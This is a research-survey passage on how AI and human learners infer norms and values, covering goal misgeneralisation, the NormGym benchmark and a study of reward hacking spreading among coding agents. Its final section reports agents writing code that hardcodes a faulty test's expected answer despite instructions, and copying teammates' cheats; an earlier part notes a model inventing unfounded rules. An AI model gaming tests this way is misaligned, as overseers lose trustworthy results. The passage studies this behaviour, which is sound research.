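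Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, search the space of computer programs, in effect the most general grammar available. A language model receives observations of somebody's actions and writes many short Python programs that might produce the same behaviour, such as one that picks up toys and puts them on chairs. Each program predicts a single next action. The method gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε, a small allowance for error, among the others. With ε at 0.1 and six possible actions, a correct prediction scores 0.9 and a wrong one 0.02, so one mistake lowers a program's score by a factor of 45 relative to a correct prediction. Bayes' rule combines these scores with a prior that favours short programs.

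The researchers tested the method on ten hand-written characters in a gridworld and on robot helpers in a simulated household, where it was up to 50 per cent more accurate than the alternatives at predicting the next action. They also recorded people playing in the gridworld and asked others to predict what the players would do. The method predicted the players' actions about as well as people did, and better than AutoToM.

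Short programs work here because the method only has to predict behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simplicity can't separate people's values from their mistakes, and Jha and colleagues avoid this problem by not trying to separate them. A program with the rule "in boots, go round the carpet" would predict behaviour in the office perfectly, but it would not reveal whether people go round because of a norm, because boots slip on carpet, or out of habit. A newcomer deciding whether to cross in boots needs to know the reason.

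Some researchers drop the Bayesian calculation as well. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents share a resource that they can deplete. In each round, every agent proposes a norm in a sentence or two, and the group votes on the proposals. The agents aren't limited to a fixed list of norms, but the vote only decides which norm the group adopts. It doesn't measure how well a norm explains anyone's past behavior, so the simulation models how groups create norms rather than providing a way to infer existing ones.

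### Learning several values at once

Most of these methods infer a single reward or rule, although people often choose between several values. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn both what each value means in a particular setting and how much each agent cares about it. They represent the meanings as a function that scores every situation on each value, and the priorities as a set of weights, one per value, which can differ between agents. The learner infers them from agents' behaviour and from comparisons between pairs of possible courses of action.

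The learner starts with the names of the relevant values, just as learners in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulated society start with six principles. The designers also assumed that these values were the main influence on agents' choices and that agents combine them in a weighted sum. Both test cases, one with a team of firefighters and the other with drivers choosing routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's, used simulated agents.

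A learner that assumes people value options by a weighted sum of features can rule out someone's actual values even when no feature is missing. Suppose one route scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, a second scores 4 for each, and a third scores 0 for safety and 10 for speed. A driver who wants a reasonable amount of both takes the second. No weights that add up to 1 can explain this choice, because the second route is then always worth 4 and the better of the other two is always worth at least 5. The learner would have to treat the choice as a mistake, however often the driver made it.

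Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues met a further problem in the road network, where some values were correlated. If the safer roads are usually also the quieter ones, a driver's choices don't reveal whether the driver cares about safety or quiet. Bobu and colleagues' robot had the same difficulty with the laptop and people's clothes, but in the road network both values are among the candidates.

### What a larger space costs

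With a small set of candidates, a learner needs little evidence and only simple computations, and the designer can leave out rewards that make inference unreliable. But as the carpet example shows, a small set may not include the right value. Enlarging the set creates other problems, and the extra computation may be the least serious of them.

How much evidence a learner needs depends on the prior probability of the truth, not directly on the number of candidates. In the carpet example, 22 people in boots made up for a prior of one in a million. A learner that considered 10⁴⁰⁰ candidates equally likely would need more than 1,400 observations of the same strength. The Minecraft assistant needed far fewer observations because its training had made nearly all possible arrangements extremely improbable.

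A large space of rules also contains some that fit by accident. Suppose the newcomer has watched ten people, five of whom went round the carpet, and knows 1,000 irrelevant facts about each of them, such as whether their surname has an even number of letters. If each fact is true of a random half of people, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one fact perfectly separates the five who went round from the five who walked across. With 20 people, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent. More evidence removes most of these coincidences, but a child or a newcomer often has to act after one or two examples, when only a prior can help.

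Each source of that prior introduces its own errors. A preference for short rules favours those that are short in the designer's vocabulary. A collection of examples favours what people have already built or done. A language model will probably generate common norms, such as one about dirty boots, long before one that only this office has. People's prior has the same weakness, so they sometimes break local rules in a foreign country.

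A larger hypothesis space also makes it harder to notice that the right hypothesis is missing. Both of the newcomer's explanations visibly failed, but a learner with 138,600 rules to choose from would probably have found one that fitted the first few dozen people fairly well. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem for any test like theirs, and think the only solution is a larger and more varied set of observations, which no single wrong rule is likely to explain in full.

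They also suggest, but have not tested, a compromise in which the learner starts with a small space and switches to a larger one when no candidate explains the evidence. The newcomer would begin with two explanations, see far more crossings than the first allows and far fewer than the second predicts, and start to consider rules about who is crossing. The 200 observations would then be enough to identify the rule, provided that the newcomer had noted people's footwear before it seemed relevant.

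## Whether trained agents pick up unfamiliar norms

The learners described so far mostly start with a list or grammar of candidates and a prior that a designer can read. A neural network trained by trial and error has neither. Training adjusts millions of numbers until the network earns a high reward, and many settings of those numbers can produce the same reward in training but different behaviour elsewhere. The setting that training reaches depends on the network's architecture, the training method and what the network learned before. These act like a prior because they favour some explanations of the reward over others. This prior is not written down, and researchers usually discover it only when they test the network in a new environment.

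### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every level. By Bayes' rule, each level left the odds between them unchanged, so more levels of the same kind could not have distinguished the two goals.

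The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The designers had rewarded the right thing, so a more careful reward function would not have helped.

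Langosco and colleagues compare this to partial identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning. Unlike the trained agent, which showed no sign of uncertainty, a Bayesian learner with even priors would have stayed undecided between the coin and the right-hand end, and could have asked which was the goal or chosen a route that served both.

The agent could also have learned the goal of reaching the wall at the end of the level, rather than "go right", so the researchers made that wall permeable. The agent walked through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of one agent had learned different wrong goals from the same training.

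More varied training helps agents learn the intended goal. In a game where the goal was a coin, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere in it. The amount of variation needed differs between tasks. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese, agents trained with the cheese near the top right corner kept using its location as a guide until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area. More generally, a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation.

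### Predicting what a network will prefer

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did. A much larger study found the opposite, so this result doesn't establish that such networks generally favour colour.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small random mazes. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. The researchers tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes for each pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first. Some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had met in training.

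The agents chose between pairs of objects fairly consistently, even though their training had rewarded them for reaching one object and had not taught them how to choose between two. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, the researchers gave each object a score and assumed Boltzmann-rational choices. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in about 90 per cent of the rest. Shape usually mattered more than colour, with crosses having the strongest influence and black the weakest.

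An agent's preferences also depended on its history. After the second stage, it still valued features it had learned to value in the first, even if the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young found that a simple model could predict much of this. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of a number for its shape and a number for its colour. Each stage of training raises the value of the rewarded object to a fixed level, say 3, and shape takes two thirds of any increase. An agent trained on a red cross ends up valuing crosses at 2 and red at 1. If it then trains on a blue cross, the shape is already worth 2, so the blue cross's value has to rise by only 1. Crosses rise to 2.67 and blue to 0.33, while red stays at 1. The red cross is now worth 3.67 and the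 blue cross 3, so the agent picks the red one in about 66 per cent of choices between them, although its latest training rewarded only the blue one.

The full model has 57 parameters, shared across 298 agents, and also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that used only the last stage did worse. A version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model, so order matters less than the example suggests.

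This is encouraging because it shows that a network's unwritten prior can have a structure that researchers can recover. But recovering it took hundreds of agents that differed only in their training goals. They shared the same architecture and kind of maze, and the researchers trained each agent only once. The yellow gem suggests that the preference for shape may not hold for other networks.

### Habits that language models bring with them

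Large language models go through several stages of training before they meet any particular community, so they arrive with many preferences already. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reliably used a key to open a door in its way, but was also drawn to keys that had no use in its task. The paper suggests that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games.

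Models also have social habits that make some norms easier for them to follow than others. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) placed six models in simulated group chats, each with a hidden norm. Some of the norms formed opposing pairs, such as addressing members by title or by first name. On average, the models complied with informal address 99 per cent of the time and with formal address 64 per cent. They also followed norms for full answers more readily than norms for brief ones. A test with only informal groups would therefore have overstated how well the models learn norms.

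Such habits can outweigh the values an experimenter gives a model. Gupta and colleagues simulated societies of agents that began with either altruistic or selfish norms about a shared resource. Where the resource grew back quickly, the choice of language model accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in how long a society lasted, while the mix of starting norms accounted for 2 per cent. The models in that study are now old, so the particular differences between them may have disappeared.

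### Fifty arbitrary norms

To find out whether a model can learn a norm, rather than recognise one it already knows, researchers need norms that nobody would guess. NormGym, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, has 50 of them in four families:

- 12 access norms, such as "no one may leave through the bottom door"
- 11 procedure norms, such as "move only on even-numbered turns"
- 16 coordination norms, each requiring a queue of a certain shape, such as a zigzag
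- 11 allocation norms, such as "people in orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom and blue by the right"

The newcomer joins a café with five to nine other agents, all controlled by scripts. It has to reach a place, such as the counter or a chair, and then leave. It earns 10 for each of these two goals and loses 0.1 for each step, 5 for bumping into someone and 20 for breaking the norm. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red cross, visible to everyone for one step. At least one scripted agent doesn't know the norm, so the newcomer can learn from that agent's mistakes as well as its own.

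After every step, the newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. The researchers freeze this belief after 200 steps and test it in six new episodes, three in the same café and three in a different place, such as a bank or a library. They arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. To succeed, the newcomer must reach both goals without breaking the norm.

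| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best network trained from scratch | 44.4% | 0% | 0% | 9.1% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
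| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person on each norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% | 88% |

The tasks themselves were easy for the best models. Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7 per cent of its goals in the café, so most of its failures were norm violations. GPT-5.6 Sol had particular trouble with queues. It handled them well when told their shape but seldom worked out the shape for itself. Four smaller open models succeeded in at most 3.3 per cent of café episodes.

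The human figures show that people can solve these tasks, which is what Li and colleagues wanted to check, but they don't show that the average person does better than Claude Opus 5. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random set of 25, which makes about four attempts per norm, and the table gives the best result for each norm. If each attempt either succeeded or failed, with a 41 per cent chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed 88 per cent of the time.

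The networks trained from scratch had a million steps to learn each norm instead of 200, and each norm had its own network. They learned from reward alone and produced no written belief. In the café, they reached nearly all their goals when the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, but with the penalties the best of them reached 16 per cent. They spent more than half their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the test episodes they only waited.

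Waiting is a sensible response when an agent can't tell what triggers a penalty. Under the norm about even-numbered turns, an agent that walked 20 steps and ignored the norm would break it ten times and lose 200 points, while its two goals would earn only 20. Standing still for 100 steps loses 10. These networks learned from the penalty that moving lost points, but they did not work out which moves were allowed.

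### What the models learned from

To track when the models' beliefs changed, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate each written belief from 1 to 7 for how well it matched the true norm. When 30 people checked a sample, they agreed with about 70 per cent of the ratings and disagreed with 14 per cent. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, even though the models kept breaking the norm and receiving marks for it.

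Seeing others comply hardly improved a model's beliefs. Seeing others violate a norm helped more, but less than the model's own violations did. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six cells of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, the other agents made 173 such moves and received no marks for them. The model kept its belief until it received a mark itself.

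The community in NormGym marks every violation, so one unmarked move should have been enough to rule this belief out. The model may have allowed for unmarked violations. But even at an assumed marking rate of 1 in 20, the 173 unmarked moves would have counted against its belief by about 7,000 to 1. Oldenburg and Tan's Bayesian learner treats every action as evidence, so it would have taken these moves into account, but it had the opposite fault of mistaking habits for norms.

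How the researchers presented the evidence may explain part of the difference. The prompt told the model in words when it had received a mark, but other agents' marks appeared only in the picture. The model's memory covered the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps with a mark, so ordinary compliance soon dropped out of it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 173 moves came at about three per step, which kept around 30 of them in the model's memory at any time.

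A newcomer that learns mainly from its own violations has trouble unlearning false prohibitions. If it wrongly believes that a corner of the café is off limits, it stays away and never learns that it could have gone in. Only other people's unpunished visits can correct it. Claude Opus 5's final beliefs fit this explanation. It often listed four or more rules, of which 43 per cent were additions with no basis in the true norm and another 29 per cent restated the task. The largest group of additions, 41 per cent, concerned zones or regions. In one run it described a queue correctly but also invented a route to the exit and several areas to avoid.

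Many of these additions may only have made the newcomer walk further, which would explain why Claude Opus 5 still had the highest score.

Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol was succeeding by imitation. They took eight norms it had followed perfectly and gave all the scripted agents an unrelated habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which each forbade using a door, and in one it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the newcomers in Wynn and colleagues' exam groups, which copied everything, but those newcomers used a much smaller model.

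Some evidence suggests that models learn from other people's compliance in conversation. In Jacniacki and Bilski's group chats, the more often other members had followed the norm before a model first broke it, the less often Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke it afterwards. The correlations were modest, at −0.33 and −0.24, and the four open models showed no such pattern. The correlations may overstate the learning, because a model would also tend to break a norm later and less often if the norm suited its habits. But this effect would probably have appeared in the open models too.

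The norms in these chats were also familiar, such as giving short answers or joking about bad news. A model trained on millions of conversations only has to recognise which of these norms a group follows. In NormGym, it has to work out a rule it has probably never seen, so knowing many familiar norms helps little.

### Training a model to learn norms

If models neglect other people's behaviour because their training never rewarded them for using it, more training might help. Li and colleagues tried training Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, which came from the same families. For example, a model trained on some queue shapes had to learn a different one.

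The comparison covered four kinds of exercise. In the first, the model saw a record of what had happened and picked the norm from a list. In the second, it chose a permitted action that brought it closer to its goal. In the third, it judged whether another agent's move broke the norm. The fourth combined the second and third.

| Exercise | Score on the exercise, before and after training | Success in the full test after training |
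|---|---|---|
| Pick the norm | 16.6 → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose an action | 26.0 → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge others' moves | 53.4 → 79.9% | 0% |
| Choose and judge | 39.7 → 70.2% | 13.7% |

Both columns show results for norms the model had not trained on. Before training, it never succeeded in the full test. The model clearly learned the exercises, and what it learned applied to new norms of the same family. However, it could rarely use this to learn a norm while moving around the café. The best result was seven successes in 51 episodes (13.7 per cent). The trained models' beliefs still hardly changed in response to what other agents did.

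None of the exercises rewarded a model for changing its belief at the right moment, so this result doesn't rule out that another training method would work. It is also weak evidence about large models, because the researchers trained only one model, which had four billion parameters.

### What the test leaves out

NormGym measures how well agents transfer to unfamiliar norms and rearranged rooms, which is one kind of scaling. Its community differs from a human one because the inhabitants are scripted, the single norm never changes, and every violation is marked immediately. Jacniacki and Bilski found that models backed down after 80 per cent of direct complaints but only 61 per cent of mocking ones, so less obvious sanctions would probably lower the scores. The test also doesn't measure whether the newcomer would enforce the norm on others, which Li and colleagues count as part of normative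 competence.

The newcomer has another advantage because the researchers keep asking it what the norm is, which reveals that there is one. Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026), in *LoSoNA*, tested how much difference this makes. They showed eight models 38 group chats in which members followed an unstated norm, then asked for the next message. Claude Fable 5 complied in 47 per cent of the chats without special instructions, and in 82 per cent when the prompt mentioned that there might be a norm. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance rose from 37 to 84 per cent. These two models could evidently infer many of the norms but often didn't look for them.

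The other six models gained little or nothing from the hint, and one of them did worse with it. The set of chats is small. Winiarek and colleagues also used Gemini 3.1 Pro as both a judge and a participant, so the result for Claude Fable 5 is more convincing than the one for Gemini.

Models newer than those tested in NormGym, such as Claude Opus 5.5, are already in use, so Claude Opus 5's result of 55.3 per cent does not show the limit of what language models can do. The uneven use of evidence is harder to attribute to weak models, since GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two best models in the test, still ignored the 173 moves.

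### Copying a forbidden shortcut

Models sometimes respond to what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would always fail it. Every agent had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could still cheat, for example by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

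Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code. Among these, 94 per cent of those that saw a cheat labelled "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Most of the 17 experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, but accepted cheats had the same effect on every OpenAI model that Vaid tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which ignored 173 moves in NormGym.

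The label was not good evidence that the rule had changed. The agents knew that the system automatically accepted any code that passed the visible tests, so a successful cheat would get the label whether or not the rule still applied. By Bayes' rule, the label should not have changed an agent's belief that the rule applied. The label did show that the system would accept a cheat. Many agents seem to have treated this as permission, and some gave the acceptance as their reason for copying. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, the share of agents who copied it fell from 96 to 68 per cent.

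That is still a large share, and Vaid offers a second explanation, that the record gave agents a method. They had a problem that honest code could not solve, and a teammate's code showed them how to pass. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected nearly every cheat. Even so, 34 per cent of the agents who then saw the cheat copied it, several times the rate among agents working alone. These agents saw the rejection alongside a working example of the cheat, and the example seems to have influenced them more, even though a visible sanction ought to teach observers what is forbidden.

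The agents learned even less from honest behaviour. After seeing that six teammates had submitted honest code and failed, 14 per cent of agents cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. Presumably they concluded that honest code would not pass the test.

This may help explain the contrast with NormGym. There, a newcomer could benefit from other agents' moves only by comparing them with its own belief about the norm, whereas agents in Vaid's experiments could use a teammate's code as it was. They even copied a cheat more readily when the record presented it as a teammate's work (84 of 84) than as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84). This is only a plausible explanation, because the tasks differ in many other ways.

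The behaviour the agents picked up also did not persist as a rule would. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, where the record had no labels, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

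Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so a model can see an accepted violation and still follow the stated rule. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites a study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and agents may have less reason to copy in other kinds of work.

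Honest teammates had little influence by example, but they could reduce cheating by speaking up. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 when a teammate posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 when two teammates did. But the warning had to come early. Once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite it.
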